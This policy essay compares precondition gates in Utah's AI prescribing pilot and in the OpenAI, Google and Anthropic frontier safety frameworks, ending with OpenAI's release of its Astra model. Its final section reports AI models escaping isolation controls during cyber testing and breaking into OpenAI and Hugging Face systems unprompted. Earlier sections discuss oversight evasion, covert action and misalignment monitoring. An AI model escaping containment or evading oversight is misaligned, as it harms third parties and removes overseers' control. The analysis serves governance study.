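# Precondition gates: what developers must show before deploying a capability

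## What is a precondition gate?

A precondition gate is a rule that bars a developer from taking a step until the developer has shown that it meets stated requirements. The step may be deployment, which means putting a system to use, either by customers or at scale inside the company. It can also be a later move to wider use or lighter supervision. Regulators use gates for medical devices, financial firms and driverless cars. The companies that build the most capable AI models now also set gates for themselves in published policies called frontier safety frameworks, which set out the safeguards required for dangerous capabilities.

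Since autumn 2026, a pilot in Utah has let an AI system from the company Nolla Health prescribe acne creams and gels to adults without an office visit. The system chooses from a fixed set of treatments based on facial images and a structured questionnaire. According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), a licensed physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients before it goes out. For the next 500 patients, the system prescribes on its own, and a physician reviews its decisions afterward, each day. After that, physicians review a sample once a week. The pilot ends on 5 October 2027.

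### The six parts of a gate

Every gate has a *trigger*, the finding or event that brings it into force. For Nolla, the trigger was a plan to let software do something that Utah reserves for licensed professionals. A company with such a plan needs a regulatory mitigation agreement, a contract in which the state relaxes a rule for one product for a limited time. The state's Division of Professional Licensing also signed Nolla's contract, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026).

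Utah is still working out where such a trigger should lie. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) describes a draft law on clinical AI that the AI office posted on 24 November 2026. The draft's main criterion is "meaningful review", which requires a licensed clinician to assess each output for the particular patient before that patient receives it. Under that definition, Nolla's system has meaningful review for at most its first 100 patients.

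The *prerequisite* is what the developer must show before the gate opens. A staged scheme should specify what result would keep the system at its current stage. Press accounts of Utah's pilot give patient counts, but these show only volume. Any app with enough customers reaches its hundredth patient, even if the physician keeps having to correct its prescriptions. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a pilot can apply for lighter review only after physicians and the AI have agreed in at least 95% of cases, with no missed hard stops, over hundreds of cases. A hard stop is a built-in rule that makes the software block a patient or hand the patient to a human, such as when the patient is under 18, is pregnant, or has severe acne. If the software misses even one hard stop, or the agreement rate is below 95%, physicians continue to approve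 every prescription.

The office's account of the stages differs from the press account in several details.

| Stage | ASCO AI in Oncology | Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy |
|---|---|---|
| Full review | One physician approves each prescription, for 100 patients | Two independent Utah-licensed physicians approve each prescription |
| Review after the fact | Daily, for 500 patients | Weekly |
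| Sampling | Weekly sample | Monthly audit of at least 10% of prescriptions |

The office is describing its treatment pilots in general. Nolla's exact terms, which the company has promised to follow, are in a schedule to its contract. The mismatch still matters. A stage of 100 patients can't produce hundreds of cases unless some patients return for repeat prescriptions, and a reader who knew only the counts would not know that a bad result could keep the system from advancing.

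*Evidence* is the material that shows whether the developer has met the prerequisite. Here it is mostly physicians' verdicts on the AI's prescriptions, plus logs of hard stops, complaints and cases passed to a human. Participants report on these monthly and quarterly, and outside auditors and academic health organisations review decision logs with patients' identities removed. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *Commerce News & Announcements* on 5 October 2026, the state also announced partnerships with third-party evaluators, who will vet new proposals.

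An agreement rate is weaker evidence if the physicians are biased towards the company or the software. ASCO AI in Oncology identifies Nolla's chief medical adviser as one of the physicians overseeing the pilot, so the office may be using "independent" to mean only that the two reviewers judge separately. Physicians will also probably agree with the AI more often if they see its choice before forming their own view.

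The *decision-maker* rules on whether the evidence is good enough. In Utah, the AI office cannot grant relief unless the profession's regulator also signs. Applicants may propose their own benchmarks, which the two agencies then approve or change. The state's Medical Licensing Board can object but cannot veto a decision. Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program* reports that on 20 April 2026 the board urged the AI office, in a letter, to suspend an earlier pilot in which the company Doctronic uses AI to renew prescriptions for chronic conditions. Eleven of the board's 14 members signed the letter. State officials replied the next day in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), and the AI office still counts Doctronic among its pilots.

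A gate also needs a *consequence of failure*, because without one the requirement is only advice. If a Utah pilot misses a benchmark, that "stops the advance", in the office's words, and the system stays under its current supervision. If there is a severe adverse event, a data breach or a critical system failure, the company must report it within 24 hours, autonomous prescribing pauses at once, and physicians go back to reviewing everything. If a company breaks the agreement, the state may remove it from the programme immediately, under the Utah statute reproduced in FindLaw's *Regulatory mitigation agreements*.

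*Exceptions* let a developer through a gate without meeting the prerequisite. The section of Nolla's contract on general duties, which include safeguards, begins "Unless the Office determines otherwise in writing". The parties can also change the safety protocol itself if they all sign. Such clauses are often sensible because a protocol may contain a mistake, but they also mean that the published numbers can be waived or changed in writing.

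Utah can make exceptions only to state law. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that if Nolla's system is a medical device, it may need permission from the US Food and Drug Administration. If it does, the app must also pass a federal gate that Utah cannot waive.

### Liability, disclosure and bans

Utah's programme combines gates with other kinds of rule, such as liability, which applies after harm. A patient injured by Nolla's system can still sue for malpractice, and the contract bars the company from disclaiming that responsibility in its terms of service. Liability may well make a company careful, but it lets the company decide how careful to be and doesn't require it to get permission before starting.

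A disclosure duty is even lighter. A 2024 Utah law requires providers in regulated occupations to disclose when a person is dealing with AI. A company can comply fully while offering a poor product, as long as it is open about what the product is.

A ban forbids the step no matter what the developer can show. No prescribing pilot in Utah may prescribe controlled substances, and Nolla's system may not prescribe isotretinoin, a powerful oral acne drug, however often physicians agree with the system. A ban can become a gate, though. The AI office says that it excludes nothing forever and that it requires more evidence when the risk is higher. But until it specifies the evidence required for a drug such as isotretinoin, developers don't know what they must show, and the exclusion works as a ban.

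These rules can also depend on one another. Utah requires each company to prove, before it enrols any patients, that it has malpractice insurance covering its AI or that it insures itself. The requirement is meant to ensure that a patient who later wins a lawsuit can collect.

### Approval once, in stages, or until further notice

At some gates, the decision-maker approves a product once, based on evidence from before real use. In Utah's entry review, for example, the office checks the proposal, outside clinicians and a working group of the medical board comment on it, the applicant revises it, often several times, and the agencies sign. But rare failures tend to appear only in use, and by then the burden of proof has shifted from the developer to whoever wants the product withdrawn.

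Staged approval keeps the burden on the developer for longer. Each stage limits how the system may be used, and the limits loosen from one stage to the next. While the system treats its first 100 patients, a physician can catch a bad prescription before it reaches a pharmacy, and the same check provides evidence for the next decision. Looser stages provide less evidence. During full review, the state can know the agreement rate across all cases. Under a 10% sample, up to nine in ten prescriptions go unread, and nobody else checks them before they go out. The state therefore gets its best evidence while supervision is closest, and has to extrapolate from it to later stages.

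Approval can also be revocable. Utah may end an agreement at any time and for any reason, and the company has no property right in taking part. An initial term lasts at most 12 months, and the office may grant up to two extensions of 12 months each, so no company can stay in the programme for more than three years. The expiry date may well matter more than the power to revoke. An official has to decide to revoke an agreement, perhaps when the company has many satisfied customers, but permission lapses at the end of a term unless the company asks for more time and the office agrees.

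### When does a gate bind?

A gate is binding when it makes a developer delay, restrict or abandon a step that it would otherwise have taken. Nobody can observe what the developer would have done without the gate, so an observer has to infer it and specify exactly what is being imagined away. Without Utah's whole programme, the state's ordinary rules would have kept Nolla's AI from prescribing, and compared with those rules the agreement only loosened restrictions. To test the gate itself, an observer should imagine that Nolla still had permission but did not have to go through the stages. The gate was binding if Nolla would then have let its system prescribe unsupervised from the first patient.

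Nolla has a financial reason to skip physician review. Subscriptions start at $4.99 a month (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*), and having two physicians read each prescription must cost a good part of that. But a young medical company also has reasons of its own to check its first hundred cases, most obviously the risk of a malpractice suit. If Nolla would have paid physicians to read those prescriptions anyway, the full-review stage only made the company's own plan a contractual requirement.

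Suppose that in two years every Utah pilot has moved through every stage on time and the state has refused nobody. That record would be hard to interpret. The applicants may have known the standard and worked until they met it, in which case the gate improved their preparation before the state reviewed them. Weak companies may have stayed away or launched in a state with looser rules, which would protect patients only in Utah. Or the test may have been so easy that any applicant would have passed.

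Nolla's own numbers fit more than one of these explanations. At launch, the company reported that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its system's recommendations in real cases. The threshold for leaving full review is 95%. The two figures may not measure quite the same thing, but if they do, Nolla had met the threshold before the pilot began. That could be because the company had worked hard to be ready, or because somebody had set the threshold just below its existing score.

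Utah's public list of pilots cannot settle the matter, because it covers authorised pilots and so leaves out anyone who applied and failed. Other kinds of evidence can help:

- Refusals are the plainest sign, provided the applicant was able to go ahead. Turning away a company with no working product changes nothing.
- Delays count if the developer had a dated plan from before the review. Without one, a gate that binds looks the same as ordinary slowness.
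- Withdrawn applications can reveal companies that looked at the standard and gave up. To find the ones that never applied, an observer has to look for similar products on sale where no such gate exists.
- Narrowed permissions appear in the gap between what a company first proposed and what it finally signed.
- Reversals, in which a system drops back to a tighter stage, are the best answer to the suspicion of an empty test. Somebody has acted on a bad result after launch, when doing so costs the company business.

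Doctronic's pilot is an example of narrowing. Under the original agreement, its AI could move out of full review after 250 prescriptions in total. Prescriptions for a common blood pressure pill could have filled that quota, so the AI could have left full review for a rarely used drug after hardly any cases involving that drug. The office has since changed the rule to require 250 prescriptions for each group of medications. With ten groups, that would mean 2,500 prescriptions under full review instead of 250. After full review, physicians check a random sample of about 10%, according to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*. The office also removed butalbital and flecainide from the list of drugs the AI may renew.

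These changes tightened the terms of an existing agreement, which is better evidence that the gate constrained Doctronic than a record of approvals alone would be. But they don't yet prove it. If Doctronic had few customers for the two drugs and was far from 250 prescriptions in total, the new terms prevented little that it was about to do. Monthly prescription counts for each group of drugs, before and after the change, would show how much the company gave up.

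## What must frontier AI developers show before release?

In Utah, state officials decide whether Nolla's software qualifies for lighter review, but the companies that build the most capable AI models mostly decide for themselves whether those models are ready for release. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have each written a frontier safety framework, and each company runs the tests, judges the results and can change its own framework.

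The frameworks share a basic design. The developer names abilities that could help cause a catastrophe, such as guiding a novice through making a biological weapon. For each ability, it describes a capability threshold, the level at which its usual precautions would no longer be enough, and tests new models against it. A model that reaches the threshold needs stronger safeguards, which may include training the model to refuse dangerous requests, monitoring its use, limiting who has access, and protecting its weights (the learned numbers a thief would need to run a copy). The frameworks differ most on what happens when the safeguards are not ready.

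### OpenAI's five steps

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which dates from April 2025, still appears to be in force. In a separate document on its legal duties, published in May 2026, OpenAI (2026) called the framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

The framework covers three kinds of ability: helping to make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research. It addresses only "severe harm", by which OpenAI means harm that kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. An earlier version also covered persuasion, which OpenAI dropped in 2025 because it did not fit the new criteria.

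Before releasing a model, OpenAI goes through five steps:

1. OpenAI runs automated capability tests. It tests every frontier model it plans to release, major new agents that only its staff will use, and existing models whose conditions of use change substantially. For each test it chooses in advance a score that would suggest a model may have reached a threshold. The testers use a version of the model that almost never refuses and give it the best available supporting software, to approximate what a determined attacker could get out of it.
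2. Staff compile the results in a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee of OpenAI leaders. The group can find that the model has crossed a threshold or that it has not. It can also ask for a deeper study, such as laboratory trials or attempts by experts to misuse the model.
3. If the model has crossed a threshold, staff write a Safeguards Report. They list the ways in which the planned deployment could lead to severe harm, match each one to specific safeguards, present evidence on how well those safeguards work, and estimate the remaining risk.
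4. The group judges whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. It can recommend deployment, ask for more evidence, or propose stronger safeguards or different conditions of deployment.
5. OpenAI's chief executive, or a person the chief executive designates, makes the final decision.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group sees the evidence but cannot veto a release. Leadership appoints its members, can reject its advice, and can decide without that advice, since OpenAI specifies that the group cannot "filibuster". The board may reverse a decision, but a release does not need its approval first. The chief executive could therefore go ahead with a release against the advice of the company's experts. Doing so quietly would probably be hard, because employees can ask for a summary of the test results and of the group's recommendation.

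### High and Critical thresholds for cyberattacks

OpenAI sets two thresholds for each kind of ability, High and Critical. In cybersecurity, a model reaches High if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks. It could do that by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and exploitation of software flaws that matter in practice.

A model that OpenAI rates High needs security controls against theft. OpenAI must also have safeguards against misuse before outside customers can use the model. It needs safeguards against misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its developer did not intend, before its own staff can use the model at scale. Internal use is a concern because a model that can break into well-defended systems might also break through the monitoring and isolation meant to contain it.

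A model reaches Critical if, with software tools but no human help, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems. It also reaches Critical if, given only a broad goal, it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets. In either case, OpenAI must halt development until it has specified safeguards and security controls adequate for such a model.

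Version 2 of OpenAI's framework does not specify the standard for passing its Critical gate. Until OpenAI specifies one, the gate works as a ban, like Utah's exclusion of isotretinoin. But OpenAI can write the standard itself, and may do so while it has a valuable model waiting. The company had expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical threshold. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that preliminary evidence in August 2026 suggested an upcoming model, Astra, might already meet it.

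### Google's capability levels and safety case

Google also uses two levels of capability. At a *critical capability level*, a model without safeguards might pose a heightened risk of severe harm. Google DeepMind (2025), the company's AI laboratory, reserves its most rigorous governance for critical levels. A *tracked capability level* is lower and concerns significant but not severe harm. Google introduced tracked levels in version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published on 17 April.

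So far there are two tracked levels. One concerns help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. A model reaches the other when it is good enough at understanding its own situation and evading basic oversight that Google can't rule out the model significantly undermining human control.

For cyberattacks, Google has only a critical level, which a model reaches by giving enough help with high-impact attacks to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale". OpenAI's definition describes things testers could watch a model do, such as exploiting a flaw without help. To apply Google's definition, someone also has to estimate how much harm would follow.

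Google tests each new frontier model before its first external release. It sets alert thresholds slightly below the critical levels, so that a model is less likely to reach a critical level unnoticed between assessments. When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google analyses the risk and draws up a response plan, which usually adds safeguards. If Google concludes that the risk is acceptable and the model is still far from the critical level, it may move the alert threshold instead. That is reasonable if the original threshold was too cautious, but it also lets Google respond to an alert by changing the threshold that triggered it.

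A model that reaches either level needs an assessment of the risk that remains after safeguards. If the model reaches a critical level, Google must also write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that it has reduced the severe risks to an acceptable level. For a model that could help attackers, Google might cite the small scale of the release, a history of few attempts at misuse, and tests showing that attackers rarely get past the model's refusals.

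Google requires an "appropriate governance function" to find the remaining risk acceptable before it releases the model. It does not name this body or its members, and it describes its governance only in general terms, as legal, compliance and safety reviews with procedures for escalation. Outsiders know that some corporate body must approve the safety case, but not whether that body can overrule executives who want to launch the model.

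The approval rule also has limits. Google may skip the capability assessment when releasing a model to a small number of trusted testers if the same unnamed function accepts the risk. For abilities that outsiders could misuse, the company needs deployment safeguards only before external release. For abilities that speed up AI research, it also needs them before high-risk internal use, such as automating that research. It can keep developing a model without these safeguards but must still meet a security requirement.

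That requirement refers to a scale from the research organisation RAND, on which higher levels protect against stronger attackers. Google recommends slightly more than level 2 for models at the critical levels for misuse, and level 4 for a model that could fully automate the work of any of its AI research teams. But Google may accept weaker security if it judges that security adequate, for instance because it matches what other developers apply to similar models.

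### Anthropic's promise to stop, and what replaced it

Anthropic used to make a firmer promise. In version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the company publicly committed itself to neither training nor deploying any model that could cause a catastrophe until it had safeguards that would keep the risks acceptable. Anthropic had to delay a model until those safeguards were ready, whatever other developers were doing.

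Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 24 February 2026, replaced that rule with two lists. The first covers what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its rivals do, and the second covers what it thinks the whole industry should do to keep catastrophic risk low. Anthropic writes of the industry-wide recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

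For models that could help people with basic scientific training make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic's own plan nearly matches its recommendations for all developers, because it expects to keep meeting the industry standard. The two differ for models that could help a well-funded team create new kinds. Anthropic thinks every developer should make a strong argument that such teams would not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, which would probably require security of about level 4 on the RAND scale. Anthropic itself plans to extend its existing protections to more uses of the model and to advise policymakers on detecting such threats early, but it does not promise level 4 security.

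The rewrite also introduced two kinds of public document. The *Frontier Safety Roadmap* sets dated goals for improving safeguards, which Anthropic calls public goals rather than hard commitments. One goal was to build an internal system that could find ways around Anthropic's biological and chemical weapons safeguards at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders for such discoveries. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), the company met this goal in October 2026, almost three months early. The goal has a clear standard, but Anthropic could have released its next model without meeting it.

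Anthropic's *Risk Reports* describe the dangers of its models, the safeguards in place, and why the company believes the benefits justify the remaining risk. Under version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the latest published version, Anthropic releases a report every three to six months rather than with each model. If it releases a significantly more capable model between reports, it publishes a separate analysis of that model. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for development and deployment.

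The misalignment section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) rests on eight main claims. These include that its models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly, and that the company would be "somewhat likely" to mitigate the catastrophic harm if a model had severe, pervasive misalignment that Anthropic had not discovered. This is more candid than simply stating that a model is safe, but the policy gives no figure for what likelihood is sufficient.

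Anthropic must still delay in two situations, both involving a "highly capable" model, roughly one that could replace Anthropic's whole research staff or dramatically speed up AI progress. If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it must delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk. This duty ends when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. If instead there is strong evidence that every competitor at that level can make such an argument, Anthropic must delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs. Neither duty covers a close race in which some competitors are careless, and Anthropic rewrote the policy because it was worried about that situation.

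Anthropic has revised the policy four times since February, in one case adding scrutiny of its Risk Reports and in another narrowing access to them. In April it gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the company's directors, the power to request outside review of the reports. In July it stopped giving unredacted reports to all staff with regular clearance, and now promises them to at least 200 employees.

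### Did Anthropic break its promise?

Anthropic's main reason for the change is a collective action problem, in which one party's sacrifice is worthwhile only if the others make it too. If one developer stops to build safeguards while its rivals continue, the least careful companies set the pace, and the developer that stopped loses influence and the chance to do safety research on the most advanced models. Google makes a similar argument about its own framework, noting that some safeguards do much less for society if other developers don't adopt them.

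The old design also gave a company a reason to find that its models had not crossed a threshold, because crossing one brought burdensome duties. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic (2026) announced that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research. Crossing it would have obliged the company to make a detailed case about the risks of misalignment. Anthropic admitted that ruling the threshold out was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. It published a report on sabotage risk anyway, so there is little sign that it was avoiding the work, but nobody outside the company could tell whether its close judgment was right. Anthropic now has less reason to avoid admitting that a model has crossed a threshold, because Risk Reports come out on a schedule and partly because the admission has fewer consequences.

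A comparison of the two texts confirms the charge that Anthropic broke a promise. The company had promised not to deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards, and it withdrew that promise because keeping it might become too great a disadvantage if rivals raced ahead. But a promise to stop matters most when stopping would put the company at a disadvantage. Anthropic also conceded that the situation it feared had not yet arisen, so it withdrew the promise before having to keep it under those conditions.

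In the company's defence, it had always called the policy a living document, and it made the change openly and explained its reasons. Keeping a promise that it expected to abandon under pressure might also have misled governments into thinking that they did not need to regulate. These points make the change more honest, but outsiders still can't rely much on a gate that the developer can remove when it becomes burdensome.

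*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, gives a mixed verdict. GovAI would rather have a company admit its constraints than retain commitments it won't follow. It values the Roadmap and the Risk Reports for their transparency, although both still rely largely on Anthropic's own reporting. Its main worry is that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Google's next revision, in April 2026, is slight evidence against this because it added the tracked levels and raised the recommended security for several critical ones, but it is only one revision by one competitor.

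On 30 November 2026 Anthropic announced that it had chosen to delay training its next-generation model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reported that the company called the decision proactive and might extend the delay if progress by January was unsatisfactory. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the industry should slow down but that stopping is neither feasible nor desirable. A voluntary delay may reduce risk as much as a compulsory one of the same length, but the company decides when it starts and what would end it. This arrangement could change, since Anthropic plans to produce a policy framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027*, 2026).

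### When a rival has already released a dangerous model

All three companies account for the possibility that a competitor will release an equally dangerous model with weaker safeguards. A marginal-risk clause lets a developer lower its own safeguards in response. The argument is that if attackers can already get the same help elsewhere, strict safeguards on a second model prevent few attacks but still inconvenience honest users.

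OpenAI has the most explicit clause. It must first "rigorously confirm" that another developer has released a model with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. It may then adjust its own requirements under three conditions:

- It assesses that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It publicly acknowledges the adjustment.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and shares information to support that claim.

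The last condition is meant to prevent a race to the bottom, but it requires little when a rival's safeguards are weak. If a rival's model blocks one dangerous request in five, a model that blocks one in four is more protective. Only the first condition could then prevent release, and OpenAI itself assesses whether it has met that one. Such an assessment can also miss risk that accumulates. A second model may be cheaper or easier to use than the first, and several developers could each decide that their own release adds little risk.

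Rivals' behaviour can also affect OpenAI's decisions when OpenAI does not invoke the clause. When the Safety Advisory Group makes its ordinary judgement about safeguards, it considers the "baseline risk" from other companies' models. The framework does not apply the three conditions to this judgement, so the group could accept weaker safeguards because of a rival's release without OpenAI announcing an adjustment.

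Google has only this informal route. It treats the abilities and safeguards of other public models as one factor in deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable. It doesn't have to disclose when this factor affects its decision, or to stay ahead of the weakest competitor.

If marginal risk plays a major role in Anthropic's decision to go ahead, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the Risk Report. Otherwise, the report needs approval only from the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer. When industry-wide risk is high and Anthropic relies partly on the marginal-risk argument, the report must compare the company's models and safeguards with those of competitors and describe what the company has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. These requirements make the argument harder to use unnoticed, but unlike OpenAI, Anthropic does not promise to stay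 more protective than the competitor it cites.

### Pass marks and judgements

The six parts of a gate show how differently the three companies have built theirs.

| Part | OpenAI | Google | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A High or Critical threshold | A tracked or critical capability level | A reporting date, or a significantly more capable model |
| Prerequisite | Safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" severe risk | Remaining risk at an acceptable level | A reasoned finding that benefits justify the risks |
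| Evidence | Capabilities Report and Safeguards Report | Tests and a risk assessment, plus a safety case at critical levels | Risk Report or analysis of a single model |
| Decision-maker | Chief executive or delegate, whom the board can overrule | An unnamed governance function | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer, plus board and trust if marginal risk plays a major role |
| Consequence of failure | No deployment at High; development halts at Critical | No external release and, for some abilities, no high-risk internal use | A duty to delay in two situations, otherwise the company's choice |
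| Exceptions | Marginal-risk clause with three conditions | Small releases to trusted testers; allowance for rivals' models | Plans and goals that the company may revise |

None of the three frameworks contains a pass mark for safeguards comparable to Utah's 95% agreement rate. Most of the numbers they do give define the trigger. For example, a model can reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement by producing a new generation of models in a fifth of the time this took in 2024, and sustaining that pace for several months.

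Even a numerical threshold can leave much to judgement. In February 2026, Anthropic's threshold for automated research was the ability to compress two years of progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one. In April the company explained that "progress" meant AI progress as a whole, not researchers' productivity. In July it added that a model would not cross the threshold if AI tools dramatically sped up research but other factors slowed it enough to keep overall progress level. Anthropic acknowledges that the threshold has been hard to define precisely.

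The standard for safeguards is almost entirely a judgement. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) advertised stronger requirements for what "sufficiently minimize" means in practice. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that the phrase means almost nothing, since sufficiently minimising the risk would be the right standard for any dangerous ability. That is a fair criticism of the phrase, but it is slightly unfair to the process, because OpenAI must also choose a way of measuring each safeguard and a threshold for its effectiveness. The framework suggests measures, such as how long it takes to fix a newly discovered way around the model's refusals. These could work as pass marks, but the framework gives no values for them, so outsiders would need to see the ones OpenAI chose for a particular release.

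A good argument for leaving room for judgement is that a developer that had to keep using an outdated test might satisfy the rule while learning little about its model. When Anthropic loosened its testing rules in October 2024, it explained that tests fixed in advance can miss new dangers or be too strict, and that its most accurate tests changed often.

Precise rules make failures easier to find. The first version of Anthropic's policy required tests every three months. In a review of the policy's first year, Anthropic reported that it had completed its latest round of tests three days late, and that tests in one area had not been designed to establish the safety margin the policy required. The company judged that these lapses posed minimal risk, and it extended the testing interval to six months. It could say exactly how late it was because the policy set a deadline. To find a similar lapse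 under a standard like "sufficiently minimize," a reviewer would first have to decide how much risk is too much.

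## Have frontier safety frameworks held a model back?

In August 2026, OpenAI had to apply its framework to a model, GPT-6 Astra, that might have reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. No earlier OpenAI model had come that close. OpenAI released Astra publicly on 3 September, less than four weeks after first reporting the danger. In that time it stopped some of its work on Astra, added safeguards and restricted the model's most dangerous functions. But it does not appear to have published the Critical standard that the safeguards were supposed to meet. Two earlier Anthropic releases help to separate the effect of a written gate from what a worried company would have done anyway.

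### From first warning to release

The events began in July, when OpenAI was testing how well other models could carry out cyberattacks. It had reduced their safeguards to see their full abilities. The models got past the controls meant to isolate them and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had instructed them to target Hugging Face, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. OpenAI's chief scientist told reporters that the company was not monitoring the model that escaped because it had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

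In response, OpenAI stopped its most advanced models from running in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It also paused some reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks.

On the night of 6 August, OpenAI concluded from new tests that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The company paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls, and began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, including in training and tests. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had voluntarily told the administration that it planned to delay the release (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*).

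OpenAI disclosed the two-week training pause on 18 August, when its largest planned reinforcement learning run and a significant amount of other work on Astra were still on hold. The company restarted the large run on 28 August. That run was for future versions of Astra, so restarting it did not by itself change how safe the version awaiting release was.

On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that Astra had reached the Critical threshold and said that its safeguards were good enough for release. Astra came out two days later with its most advanced cyber functions restricted.

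### An arguable finding

OpenAI could probably have argued that Astra was not Critical. The company's experts gave the model the source code of a browser and an operating system, along with some standard research tools, and asked it to break in through previously unknown flaws. The experts supervised for safety but could not suggest ideas. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra produced a working attack on the browser after 29 hours. The experts then found that this copy lacked some of the protections in the public version, and Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt its attack to that version. Within 12 hours it had also found a way to turn an ordinary user's access to the operating system into full control.

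An outside firm, Irregular, got more mixed results. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges in finding and exploiting flaws in real products, compared with 34 for OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges.

OpenAI rated the model Critical, though it could have cited Irregular's results to avoid that rating, or argued that a browser and an operating system are not the "many" critical systems the threshold requires. It had also started tightening security when it had only preliminary evidence. This is good evidence that the trigger worked, but the framework was missing the section that was supposed to come next, the standard for safeguards.

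### Specifying a standard and meeting it

Specifying a standard means writing down which results would be good enough, as an exam board does when it sets a pass mark. A student meets the standard by scoring at least that mark. The board should set the mark before it sees the scores, because otherwise it can pass anyone it likes.

Under OpenAI's framework, the halt on development at the Critical level lasts "until we have specified" safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. A separate rule requires the safeguards to sufficiently minimise the risk during development. Without that second rule, OpenAI could end the halt by writing a standard that its safeguards did not yet meet.

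OpenAI did not publish the framework update it had expected to make before any model became Critical. On 18 August it was still promising to change the framework, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reported that a rewrite was under way. When OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September, its *Path to Astra* still linked to the April 2025 framework. On 28 September, almost four weeks after the release, OpenAI was "working on a framework to codify" its new practices for training, according to its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. It still does not appear to have published a Critical standard.

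The closest OpenAI comes to such a standard is two aims in its 1 September post. Safeguards for a model like Astra must "robustly prevent" malicious users from developing new attacks on well-protected critical systems, and they must quickly detect and contain harmful actions the model takes on its own. These aims are more specific than "sufficiently minimize", but OpenAI did not specify how often a safeguard could fail and still count as robust, or how quickly it had to contain a harmful action. OpenAI also published the aims on the same day as its finding that Astra's safeguards were sufficient, so outsiders can't tell whether it chose the standard before it saw the results.

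OpenAI has a reasonable defence. The framework requires it to specify a standard, but not to publish one. In August the company wrote new security requirements for its research, and it restarted the large training run only after putting them in place. Its internal Safeguards Report, which it published only in summary because the details could help attackers, may contain exact pass marks. If Astra officially became Critical only around 1 September, the duty to halt may not have applied before the requirements were written.

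This last argument would let a company postpone the halt by postponing the finding. OpenAI instead imposed restrictions as soon as it had serious doubts, though it didn't fully halt development. Some training and testing of Astra continued because it already met the new controls, and OpenAI paused the rest until it complied. This was a different rule from the one in the framework, though it may have been safer than a complete halt in one respect, because the company could prioritize moving safety and alignment work into the more secure environments.

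### What caused the delay?

OpenAI's account of the August slowdown describes several restrictions with different causes, but news coverage tended to treat it as a single pause caused by Astra's abilities. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested it might be the first public example of a leading company slowing a model specifically over cyber concerns.

| Restriction | Reason OpenAI gave | How it ended |
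|---|---|---|
| No runs in research clusters with code execution or internet tools | Hugging Face incident | OpenAI reviewed each kind of work separately |
| Two-week pause in some training, including some for Astra | Hugging Face incident | Smaller-scale work resumed under stricter controls |
| Hold on the largest training run, for future versions of Astra | Need for safer and more secure training environments | Run restarted on 28 August |
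| Pause in Astra work that did not meet the new controls | Possible Critical capability | Work could resume once it complied |
| Limits on advanced cyber functions at release | Critical capability | OpenAI planned to widen access in phases |

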